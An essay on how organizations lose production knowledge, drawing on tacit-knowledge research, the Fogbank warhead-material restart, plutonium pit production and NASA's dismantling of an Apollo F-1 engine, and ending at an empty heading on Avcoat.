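# How organizations forget how to make things, and whether strategic skill can be lost the same way

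## What production knowledge is and how an organization loses it

An organization can have the drawings for something it once made, and the money to make it again, and still be unable to make it. This usually happens after a production gap, a period in which nobody in the organization makes the thing. A restart, or making the thing again after such a gap, requires production knowledge. This is everything an organization needs to make a thing reliably, including skills, records, tools and suppliers. Drawings are the easiest part of production knowledge to store.

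### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, drawings, numbers or code, so that others can use it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is what people can do or judge but have not written down, and perhaps could not. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a similar definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A diligent archivist can fill the gap if people merely have not written something down, but no archive will help if they cannot.

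The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the fact that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea how she does it, or the wrong idea. Polanyi worked out a rule for cycling, which Tsoukas (2002) repeats in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*: for a given angle of unbalance, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness varies inversely with the square of her speed, so at half the speed she must turn four times as sharply. This explicit knowledge is almost useless to a beginner, partly because it leaves out much else that the rider has to manage, and partly because no one can act on a rule until they have absorbed it and stopped thinking about it.

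Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people rely on a great many particulars without attending to them, so they describe their own skill poorly. A batsman, for example, watches the ball and relies on his feel of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. A pupil who succeeds in carrying out a teacher's instructions has therefore discovered something the teacher was unable to say. Polanyi applied this idea to industry as well as to sport and handicraft. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) collects his remarks on industry, including the claim that even cloth and steel manufacture depend on "unspecifiable know-how".

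Tsoukas thinks management writers have been far too hopeful about how much of this knowledge people could eventually write down. In his view, they treat tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that nobody has written down yet, when people can only display it in what they do. The history of laboratory technique gives the more hopeful view some support. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Users of the machine still need training, so this does not quite refute Tsoukas. But it shows that the tacit share of a task can shrink a good deal while people keep practising and studying it, which they stop doing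 during a production gap.

### Collins and the TEA laser

*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), is the best-known field study of the subject. It traced what happened when laboratories tried to copy the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The laser ran at gas pressures nobody else had managed, but it was modest equipment. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, asking at each for the names of others. A questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country found no more. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique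 had reached Britain.

It was easy to tell when a TEA laser worked. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that copied the laser had learned from a laboratory that already had one running, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he charted involved somebody moving for a long period. He twice heard of failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

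Some of the lasers failed because a wire was too long. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not give the lengths of wires. Collins explained to Physics Today that a builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance, or opposition to changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

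Contact between laboratories could also pass on mistakes. One laboratory supplied the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both groups' lasers worked, so the laboratory that supplied the equations had been wrong about which parts of its own practice mattered.

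Some of what Collins found was secrecy. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article holds "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities saw one another as competitors and told visitors less than they knew. Collins also granted that a new experimental field suited his thesis unusually well, and that somebody might in principle reinvent the laser without reading about it. These are real limits on his study, which covered a dozen or so laboratories. But secrecy cannot explain the banister rail, because people cannot conceal a fact they do not know. When a far more detailed article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, an American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from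 a different material.

An organization returning to its own old product has no rival withholding the details. It may also have nobody to telephone.

### Five ways of losing an ability

An organization can lose production knowledge when skilled people leave, when nobody made the necessary records or nobody can find them, when tools and suppliers disappear, or when teams forget how to work with one another. Sometimes the process depended on something nobody had noticed. These losses often happen together, but they need different remedies.

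The most familiar way an organization loses production knowledge is that skilled people leave, and losing only a few can be enough. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet Dennis reports that only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. By the same reasoning, an organization whose ability rests on two or three such people would lose it if they resigned.

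Records that survive but leave out necessary knowledge are a harder problem than missing records. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that physicists in Moscow had made for some twenty years before anyone in the West could repeat it. They were measuring Q, which expresses how slowly a vibration dies away in a crystal. The Moscow group reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere got much past 50 million until the summer of 1999, when a group in Glasgow passed 100 million after an exchange of visits. The Russians had published a good deal about their method. One of their diagrams showed the crystal hanging on a very short thread, as it did in the experiment, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was not to scale. They had written that a film of fat on the thread was important, but no vocabulary exists for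 exactly how much to use. Their publications also didn't convey how many days of failed runs an experienced experimenter would tolerate before believing a poor result. Collins suggested that experimenters publish the number of attempts a result had taken, which is easy to do and would be just as useful in a factory.

The same experiment shows that an ability can depend on the supply of a material. The Moscow physicists used a fine Chinese silk thread because they had found that other silks gave worse readings, and they gave some of it to the Glasgow group, which had been using steel piano wire. If the thread had become unavailable, both groups would have had to search for a substitute. Building skill into equipment, as happened with PCR, protects an organization against losing its best technician but makes it more dependent on the equipment's maker.

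A team's knowledge is harder to define. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports Collins's argument that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to groups and not to their individual members. Collins is writing about whole societies, but something similar seems to be true of smaller groups. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that after days at the same apparatus he and his Russian visitor "hardly needed to exchange words". People who work together for years learn whose warnings to take seriously and when to hand a job over. An employer who rehired them all separately, into new posts, would not automatically recover this knowledge.

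Unnoticed dependence is the worst of the five, because even careful record-keeping can't guard against it. Collins calls this "unrecognised knowledge": a person does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a pupil picks up the habit without realising it either. His example is the varnish that Stradivari's apprentices learned to use, whose importance researchers recognised only centuries later. A modern example is Fogbank, a warhead material that its American makers had to rediscover how to make. The dependence does no harm while production continues, since nobody has reason to change the habit or the ingredient. But a restart brings a new building, new staff and new suppliers, and may change a dozen such things at once. The organization then has to go through reinvention, which means recovering a lost ability by fresh trial and error because the surviving records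 are not enough.

The literature review *Organizational forgetting Part I* groups the influences on forgetting into individuals, processes, tools and organizational context. An unnoticed dependence can exist in any of these, which is one reason a manager who goes through such a list item by item may still miss it.

### Why the length of the gap matters

If people pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working side by side, its transfer depends on how long experienced workers and their successors are both present while work is going on. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi observed that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs even rules that the master follows without knowing it. An apprentice can learn this way only while the master has something to make.

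Suppose a worker has a forty-year career and her successor joins in her twenty-fifth year, so they overlap for fifteen years. If production stops on the day the successor arrives and resumes ten years later, they still have five years of working on it together. If it resumes after sixteen years, the veteran has left and the successor has never seen the process run, even though both may have been employed in the same building for the whole fifteen years. The organization can bring veterans back from retirement, but their own skill will have faded by then, and after another decade or two few of them will be left. Studies of Liberty ships and the Lockheed TriStar airliner have estimated how fast production knowledge fades.

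The number of skills matters as well as the number of years. Take a process that needs ten separate skills, and give each a 90% chance of surviving the gap. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten survive is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. Each skill taken alone looks safe, and yet the organization is more likely than not to have lost at least one. With fifty skills the figure falls to about half of one per cent. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten, the organization would need each to survive with a probability of about 99%.

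The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that skills are lost independently. Real skills tend to survive or vanish together, because one person often holds several of them and one plant closure scatters everyone at once. If all ten skills were always kept or lost together, the chance of keeping the full set would rise to 90%, but the organization would lose everything in the remaining 10% of cases. Under independence, it would lose four or more skills only about once in eighty times. Linked skills therefore make a loss less likely but much more severe. Keeping some skills can also mean losing others, as when a manager who can afford to retain only nine of ten specialists is certain to lose one.

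In the sum, each skill is also either intact or gone, and every loss is equally hard to repair. In practice, nine surviving skills make the tenth much easier to recover. When several are missing, people trying to restart production may not be able to tell which missing skill is causing a given failure.

### Execution and strategic competence

All of this concerns execution, which means carrying out a decision once the aim has been chosen. Strategic competence is the ability to choose worthwhile aims and to judge whether the available means can reach them. Polanyi would not have separated this kind of intellectual judgment from manual skill. He held that a doctor's diagnosis has much the same structure as a bodily skill. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to learn to recognise it at the bedside, and the ability keeps growing with practice. If judgment is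 tacit in this way, an organization can presumably lose it as it loses other tacit knowledge, when people stop using it or retire before anyone has learned it from them.

Losing skill at choosing aims could be harder to notice than losing skill at making things. The builders of a laser know at once if it doesn't work. Collins told Physics Today that when he moved on from lasers to early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not say which laboratories had a working instrument, because the physicists themselves disagreed about it. Choosing an aim is often more like building one of those detectors. The results arrive years later, mixed with the effects of many other causes, so people who choose badly may never get clear evidence that they did.

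If people kept setting the goals while AI systems did the execution, they would still practise choosing aims, which is half of strategic competence. The other half is judging means, which people have mostly learned by carrying out decisions themselves or by working closely with those who did. It is unclear whether people could keep setting goals well without that experience, or whether they would notice if they lost the ability. The record of lost production knowledge can help answer these questions only if strategic and production skills decay in similar ways.

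## Fogbank, the warhead material that had to be rediscovered

Fogbank is the code name of a material that goes into some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and use are classified. The story of how its makers lost the ability to produce it is public because members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, how well the government was managing the refurbishment of its older warheads. The auditors interviewed staff at the design laboratories and plants, wrote a classified report, and published a summary, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

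### A loss the agency saw coming

Workers at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop production and dismantle the production facility. Nobody then planned to use more of the material, so the decision looked reasonable. But the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and without tests it chose to keep old warheads in service instead of replacing them with new designs. In January 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to refurbish warheads so that they would last another 20 to 30 years. One of these was the W76, a submarine missile warhead that made up more than half of the country's deployed warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The department needed new Fogbank to refurbish it.

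The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons complex, began the W76 work in 2000. By then the records were gone, and almost everyone with expertise in making Fogbank had retired or left. Of the old facilities, only a pilot plant survived, with a few machines for making test quantities.

The case is unusual because the agency knew all this at the start. GAO reported that in 2000 NNSA listed the manufacture of Fogbank among the highest risks to the programme, seven years before the first refurbished warhead was due. The agency had also just had a warning from its refurbishment of an earlier warhead, the W87, which had cost over $300 million more than planned and run about two years late, partly because a run-down production complex was slow to restart and its technicians needed training. NNSA warned in its own review of the W87 work against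 the reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### Three precautions

NNSA planned to build a new Fogbank plant early, so that staff could relearn the process before full production began. During construction, staff would test the process on a small scale in the old pilot plant. The agency would also develop a substitute that was easier to produce, in case Fogbank proved too hard to make. The plan is hard to fault, since it allowed for delays, gaps in knowledge and failure.

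The new plant opened about a year late, which left the staff half the time they had been promised for test runs. NNSA had judged that two years of test runs would be enough to perfect the process, so it set March 2005 as the opening date and planned backwards from there, with no spare time or money in the schedule. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so its people were out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. At a late stage the agency told it to follow the stricter rules for nuclear facilities, so it had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme could settle none of this, because Y-12 ran the construction and answered to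 a different office. When the plant missed the March 2005 date, the manager took the problem to headquarters, but nobody there resolved it.

Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the funding to other, higher-priority warheads. In 2004, when the agency realized that the new plant would be late, it paid for more trials. These showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, and staff changed the process accordingly. GAO concluded that NNSA did less of this work than it had planned and missed chances to learn.

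NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review had warned against that assumption. The better reasons were that computer models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs the nuclear part of the W76, could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and that the Navy strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. The Navy's preference made sense because the country had stopped testing, but it assumed that Fogbank from a new plant would be the same material as the Fogbank in the tests, and this turned out to be the difficulty. NNSA returned to the substitute only in March 2007, when it had no usable Fogbank and the models had improved.

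### The failed batches and the bill

That month, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an effort called "Code Blue" and told the design laboratories and production plants to give Fogbank priority. The effort did not succeed in time, and NNSA postponed the first warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* dates Code Blue to September 2007, but GAO describes it as an attempt to meet the September deadline, so it must have begun earlier.

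Y-12 staff succeeded in making Fogbank again in the spring of 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late. If production stopped in 1989, as the Washington Examiner reports, the gap lasted almost two decades.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing the substitute. The remaining $24 million, the largest share, went to Pantex, the Texas plant where technicians assemble warheads, which spent the 2008 financial year on standby with no refurbished W76s to put together. Part of this money paid for the technicians to practice so that they would not lose their skills while they waited.

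Many retellings put the cost at $92 million. This figure counts the $23 million for the substitute twice, by adding it to a $69 million total that already includes it. The error probably began with *The Fog of War*, in which Jonathan Last describes the $23 million and then writes of "an additional $69 million".

The correct figure covers only the overrun and excludes what NNSA had always intended to spend on the new plant and the trials, so the full cost of the restart must have been higher. The overrun was a little over 2% of the cost of the W76 programme, which NNSA put at about $2.9 billion in 2008. The delay was probably more serious. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in warheads that it had expected to swap for refurbished ones, and NNSA raised its planned output for later years to make up the time, which left less room for further problems. NNSA eventually reduced the number of warheads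 to be refurbished, and it delivered the last of them in 2018.

### The ingredient nobody knew about

Los Alamos explained the failures in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", published in a 2009 issue of its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* and quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Most of the people who had worked on the original process "were no longer available", so the new team reconstructed it from historical records and carried it out in a building that met modern health and safety requirements. The records were thin but good enough for the team to make something close to Fogbank. The team even ran into failures like those the original scientists had noted.

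The problem was that one of the inputs was now too clean. The first makers had also cleaned it, but their method left behind some of a particular impurity, which slightly changed the structure of the material. A later step in the process worked only because of that change. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity, and the product got worse. Nobody in the 1980s had specified, measured or controlled the impurity, because nobody knew that it mattered. Desmond (2016) reports in *Chasing Fogbank* that the engineers struggled for months before they learned that their product was too pure. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount in a separate step, and monitored it from then on.

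Even if the first makers had written down everything they knew, their records would have named the input and told the reader to clean it. A conscientious successor would have used the best cleaning method available and produced a bad batch. Bringing staff back from retirement would have helped little more, because they had never known the cause either. They might have recognised the symptoms from similar failures, which could have saved some time, but someone would still have had to investigate the cause afresh.

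Visiting the old plant might have taught someone more about making Fogbank than reading its files, as happened with the TEA laser. An apprentice at Y-12 in 1985 who copied every step, including the old-fashioned cleaning, would have made good Fogbank without knowing why the process worked.

It would also have helped if the first makers had kept an analysis of the input after cleaning, including its impurities, so that their successors could compare their own input with it. Such an analysis would have recorded what was in the input, not just what the makers knew about it. Any two batches differ in many ways, so the investigators would still have had to guess which difference mattered, but they would have had a place to start.

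Continuous production would not have fully protected against this problem either. A new safety rule or a better cleaning method might still have removed the impurity. But the staff would then have seen a process that worked last month fail, with one recent change to suspect, whereas the team that restarted production had many changes to suspect and no working process to compare with its own.

The team ended up understanding Fogbank better than the people who invented it. The 1980s plant had the right conditions by luck, so the first makers could produce the material without knowing one of the reasons it worked. The later team identified that reason and learned to control it. The phrase "lost knowledge" is therefore a little misleading, because nobody at the original plant had known the most important fact.

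NNSA went further and maintained that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". It repeated this claim, with small variations, four times in a short list of questions and answers, preserved in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Outsiders cannot check the quality of a classified material. The claim to better understanding is easier to believe, since the team could put the impurity back deliberately and get a material that worked. The evidence comes from the laboratory's own account, and laboratories have an interest in reporting success, but few organizations would invent a story in which their old product had depended on imperfect cleaning.

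Desmond, who edited a magazine for software developers, concluded that even a major investment in documentation cannot capture everything. He also thought secrecy was a big part of the problem. That is plausible, because secrecy limits who may hold a document or ask about it, but GAO does not list secrecy among the causes in its public account.

### Lost expertise or bad management

Within months of the audit, people were arguing over what the Fogbank delays showed. In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times reported that the delays seemed to confirm old fears that detailed knowledge was being lost as Cold War scientists and engineers retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, told the paper, "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank". He did not think the failure had weakened the deterrent, but he took it as a reminder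 that the government has to maintain such expertise deliberately. In August, Walter Pincus of the Washington Post wrote about an untrained workforce and outdated facilities.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that advocates of the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, cited the loss of Fogbank as evidence that refurbishing existing warheads could not work in the long run. They argued that if the country could no longer make the old materials, it should design warheads that did not need them. Congress stopped funding the new warhead in 2008, the year Y-12 succeeded in making Fogbank again.

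Arms control groups read the same audit as evidence of incompetence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) argued that GAO had shown the refurbishments to be "terribly mismanaged", but had not shown a lack of technical expertise. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Refurbishment Problems Reported* (2009) summarised the audit similarly. Much of what GAO wrote supports them. The auditors noted that the plant's opening and the first warhead were each a year late, and judged that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its own plan.

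The dates support this reading more strongly than GAO's comparison alone does. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process. The plant opened in about March 2006, and Y-12 was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about two years later. The agency's estimate was therefore about right, even though it had no idea what the obstacle would be, but it was wrong about when the two years could begin. However, Code Blue added extra people and money in the second year, and the relearning might have taken longer at the pace NNSA had originally planned.

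Still, the estimate was two years because the knowledge had been lost. An agency with a running plant and experienced staff would not have needed to allow that time. Some of what GAO counts as poor management was also a loss of practice, since the construction problems came partly from people who had not built a new factory in 30 years. The Center seems to have realized that its first position was too strong. In August it wrote only that poor planning had "as much, if not more" to do with the problems than an untrained workforce or old facilities. That claim is easier to defend, given that GAO states that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material".

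Nuclear Watch New Mexico goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that the agency needed only to give Fogbank some emphasis. The agency did that with Code Blue, which missed its deadline. The staff still didn't know what was causing the failures, and they took roughly another six months to find out.

NNSA rejected both readings. In its list of questions and answers, it denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said it had simply had to build production capacity from scratch and had met the difficulties anyone would expect with a complex material, though retirements had "further complicated" the task. This is partly true, because the team did reconstruct the recipe from records, and the missing fact had never been part of that recipe. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In December 2008 the agency had told GAO that it generally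 agreed with the classified version of the audit, and one of its own laboratories used the words "lost knowledge" in its headline.

Each party had something to gain from its interpretation. Many arms control advocates worried that a loss of expertise could become a reason to resume nuclear testing, as the Los Angeles Times noted. People who wanted new warheads and plants could cite the same loss to argue for both, and NNSA had its reputation to protect. These interests do not make any party wrong, but they explain why people so seldom took the obvious middle position, that NNSA had lost an ability and then managed the recovery badly.

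In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile. The Los Angeles Times found that the warhead was in pieces at Pantex, and a Navy spokesman told the paper that none had been delivered. NNSA replied that the warhead was technically part of the stockpile because a federal council had accepted the design. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Fogbank was still delaying deliveries. NNSA denied this and mentioned a minor fault in an unrelated component. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, thought the agency had managed Fogbank badly and publicised its success too early, but agreed that Fogbank was no longer causing the delay. NNSA was probably right about 2009, since Y-12 had been making good material for a year by then, but Fogbank had certainly caused the delay before that.

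### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

The same complex has since attempted a much larger restart, the production of pits, which are the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado began making pits in 1952 and produced most of those still in the American stockpile. It stopped in 1989, in what Scheber (2025) calls a "sudden, unplanned break" in warhead production.

Rocky Flats was far better documented than Fogbank's plant. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes a Denver vault holding hundreds of boxes of the Rocky Flats plant's data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations. If a shortage of documents were the main obstacle to a restart, pit production should have been easier to restart than Fogbank production.

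Pits have proved harder. Los Alamos made about thirty in the years after 2007, then stopped again. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote that few problems in the weapons complex had been "as vexing as pit production", a line quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Options for US Nuclear Weapon Pit Production (CRS)*. Congress first set targets in law that December. It eventually settled on a schedule of at least 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025, 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030. NNSA divided the work between Los Alamos and a planned plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, which was meant to supply most of the 2030 total.

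The agency approved the first pit for its new W87-1 warhead in October 2024, a year in which the law required ten pits. Two years later it was still looking for ways to go faster, so output had evidently not reached the level it wanted. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, describe a programme to "revive" production and accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight. The agency did not set a cost baseline for the main building at Savannah River until October 2026, when it put the figure at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is over seven times what the agency expected in 2009 to spend on the entire W76 programme, before inflation. A plant at this stage is very unlikely to be making dozens of pits a year by 2030.

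Judging by GAO's follow-up on its 2009 recommendations, NNSA has a mixed record of learning from Fogbank. GAO had asked for realistic schedules with time for unexpected technical problems. It closed that recommendation as not implemented, noting that four later warhead programmes also had unrealistic schedules. It had also asked the people who build new plants to coordinate with the people who need the products. It closed that as not implemented too, and listed plutonium pits first among the materials and components still causing trouble. GAO was more satisfied with an agreement between the managers of the W87-1 and of the plutonium programme, which gives the warhead's managers a quarterly report on pit production. The manager of the W76 had no such arrangement with the builders of the Fogbank plant. GAO added that the agreement does not guarantee that pits will arrive on time.

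GAO auditors still cite Fogbank as a warning. In March 2020 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, reminded Congress of it when she testified that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. Some restarts succeed, however. In November 2026 the Department of Energy announced in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* that the government could again make another specialised weapons material, apparently at Y-12.

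The longer the old pits last, the less the delay in making new ones matters. According to the Arms Control Association, the case for the Reliable Replacement Warhead rested largely on the claim that the country could not remake its pits, until the weapons laboratories concluded in late 2006 that the existing ones would last more than 85 years. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, revisited the question in a study completed in March 2026. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that the group saw no threat to the weapons' present performance, but still encouraged NNSA to establish the ability to make pits in case ageing causes problems later.

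This advice fits the history of Fogbank well. The government closed the Fogbank plant when it needed no more of the material, then found a few years later that it did. If pits are ageing slowly, NNSA has time to build and test its plants without a schedule like the one that left the Fogbank team with one year instead of two. It has less time to learn from the people who did the work before, since someone who was 30 when Rocky Flats stopped turned 67 in 2026.

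## Apollo's rocket engine and heat shield, rebuilt from surviving hardware

NASA said in 2000 that it had the blueprints of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo astronauts to the Moon, on microfilm at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. It said a federal archive in Georgia held another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. Many people believe that NASA lost the plans and that this is why nobody can build another Saturn V. Some people who think the landings were faked claim that the rocket never worked and that NASA destroyed the plans to hide this, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017).

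NASA's answer makes the collection sound more complete than it is. The historian Dwayne Day, who has visited the archives, wrote in The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* that nothing close to a complete set of Saturn V blueprints exists, and that there never was one. The contractors who built the rocket's stages kept their own technical documents, did not share them with each other, and could discard them when their contracts ended. Much of what reached Georgia is paperwork from managing the programme. The National Archives' *Description of Records of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* lists memos, contracts, minutes and test reports, with engineering drawings scattered among the correspondence. One series is monthly logbooks listing the documents engineers had released or revised.

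Missing tooling and parts would be a bigger obstacle to building a Saturn V today than missing documents. The contractors scrapped the tooling decades ago, including the jigs that held fuel tanks ten metres across. Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General, quoted in *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?*, said the real problem was "the hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more". Day adds that engineers would not want to follow the old drawings, because alloys, welding and machine tools have all improved.

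NASA and its contractors took the most care to preserve knowledge of the F-1, the engine that powered the rocket's first stage. Its maker, Rocketdyne, ran a Production Knowledge Retention Program that filled twenty volumes. Staff also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built the engines, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. Aerospace Projects Review (2018) sets out a more careful version of the popular belief, that the blueprints survive but the technicians' notes and knowledge are "long gone". This is too strong, because the interviews preserved some of that knowledge, though they can only contain what the technicians were aware of and thought to mention.

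In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to put the F-1A, an uprated version of the F-1, into production. It counted 248 people with F-1 experience who were still active and 76 who had retired but were available. It estimated that a restart would cost $315 million, a little under a fifth of the $1.77 billion, in the same dollars, spent developing the F-1. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands, and a company hoping for an order has a reason to estimate low. But Rocketdyne had some grounds for confidence, because in 1989 it had restarted an engine line for the Delta rocket after 21 years. NASA never ordered the F-1A, so nobody has found out whether the twenty volumes are good enough to build from.

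### Taking an F-1 apart

By 2012 NASA was considering big kerosene-burning boosters for its new Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, but nobody at Marshall had real experience with kerosene engines of that size. Two engineers there, Nick Case and Erin Betts, proposed to learn by dismantling an F-1 engine from the Apollo program, and Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) describes their work. Their engine dated from December 1968 and was meant for Apollo 19, which NASA cancelled. It had spent decades in storage and was in good condition apart from some rainwater damage.

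The drawings did not fully describe the engine. Rocketdyne's engineers worked under intense deadline pressure, designing, building and firing each component and changing it until it was good enough. Workers built each engine by hand, so every engine had quirks that nobody wrote down. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* calls the blueprints incomplete, while Ars Technica maintains that every scrap of Apollo documentation is still on file. Day's visits to the archives make the Ars Technica claim hard to believe, although 3D Systems sells scanning products and benefits from the idea that drawings are not enough. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because even a complete set of drawings would show the engine as designed, which differed slightly from the engines workers built.

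Much of the difference was in the workmanship. The engine had thousands of welds, some of which would have taken a day each. Workers had also drilled by hand the hundreds of holes in the injector, a metal plate 44 inches across that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. Case noticed that one machinist had started a hole in the wrong place, then moved the drill over and finished the hole where it belonged. The makers kept the plate and would have flown with it. Betts said that engineers today might throw away parts with such flaws, and that the team wanted to learn which imperfections an engine could tolerate. The misplaced hole was evidence that somebody had judged this mistake harmless, but it did not show how much worse the mistake would have had to be for an inspector to reject the plate.

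The special tools for opening an F-1 had disappeared, so the team had to make new ones. First, the contractor Shape Fidelity measured the outside of the engine by structured light scanning, in which a projector casts stripes on a surface and two cameras record how they fall. The team designed its tools from these measurements. One bolt needed its own adapter, which the team printed from metal powder in less than half a day.

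Once the engine was in pieces, Shape Fidelity scanned each part separately. Its staff had stuck small dots on the parts in random patterns, so the software could match the dots on a loose part to those in the earlier scan and place the part exactly where it had sat. This gave the engineers a computer model of the whole engine as built, including internal clearances they could not have measured from outside. The scans were detailed enough to show soot left on the turbine blades by a test firing in the 1960s. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012), presented at a measurement conference that August, describes the scanning work.

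Marshall could not fire a complete F-1 because it had converted its old test facilities to other uses, and Huntsville had grown so much that the noise would probably have broken windows across the city. The team chose instead to fire the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the engine's propellant pumps. According to NASA's release on SpaceRef, this is often one of the first parts engineers design for a new engine. The team took one gas generator from an engine at Marshall and another from a nearly pristine engine at the Smithsonian's air and space museum. Every seal and gasket had hardened or rotted, and plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that making working replacements took a lot of time and chemical work.

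In January 2013 the team began a series of eleven firings, each lasting 5 to 30 seconds. *Blast from the Past* mentions a 20-second firing on 10 January. Engineers who had worked on the original F-1 advised the wider project, so even here the hardware was not the only source of knowledge.

The gas generator ran well, producing about 31,000 pounds of thrust, roughly 2% of a whole F-1's. The firings did not address the engine's most difficult problem, unstable burning in the main chamber, which tended to make early F-1s explode on the test stand. The designers fixed this by adding baffles to the injector. They found the arrangement by trial and error and never knew whether it was the best one. An engineer can copy the baffles from a surviving engine, but would need new analysis or tests to find out whether fewer baffles would work.

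Nobody in 2013 was trying to make the original F-1 again. Day's *A mighty thunderous silence* describes NASA's work largely as training for younger engineers. The companies that wanted to sell NASA a new version, the F-1B, planned to cut one major section of the engine from 5,600 parts to 40 and eliminate the hand welding. NASA then stopped studying such upgrades to its rocket, and the firings ended. The F-1 is therefore weak evidence that organizations forget how to make things, because NASA learned a good deal about the engine and never tried to restart production.

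### Avcoat on Apollo and Orion

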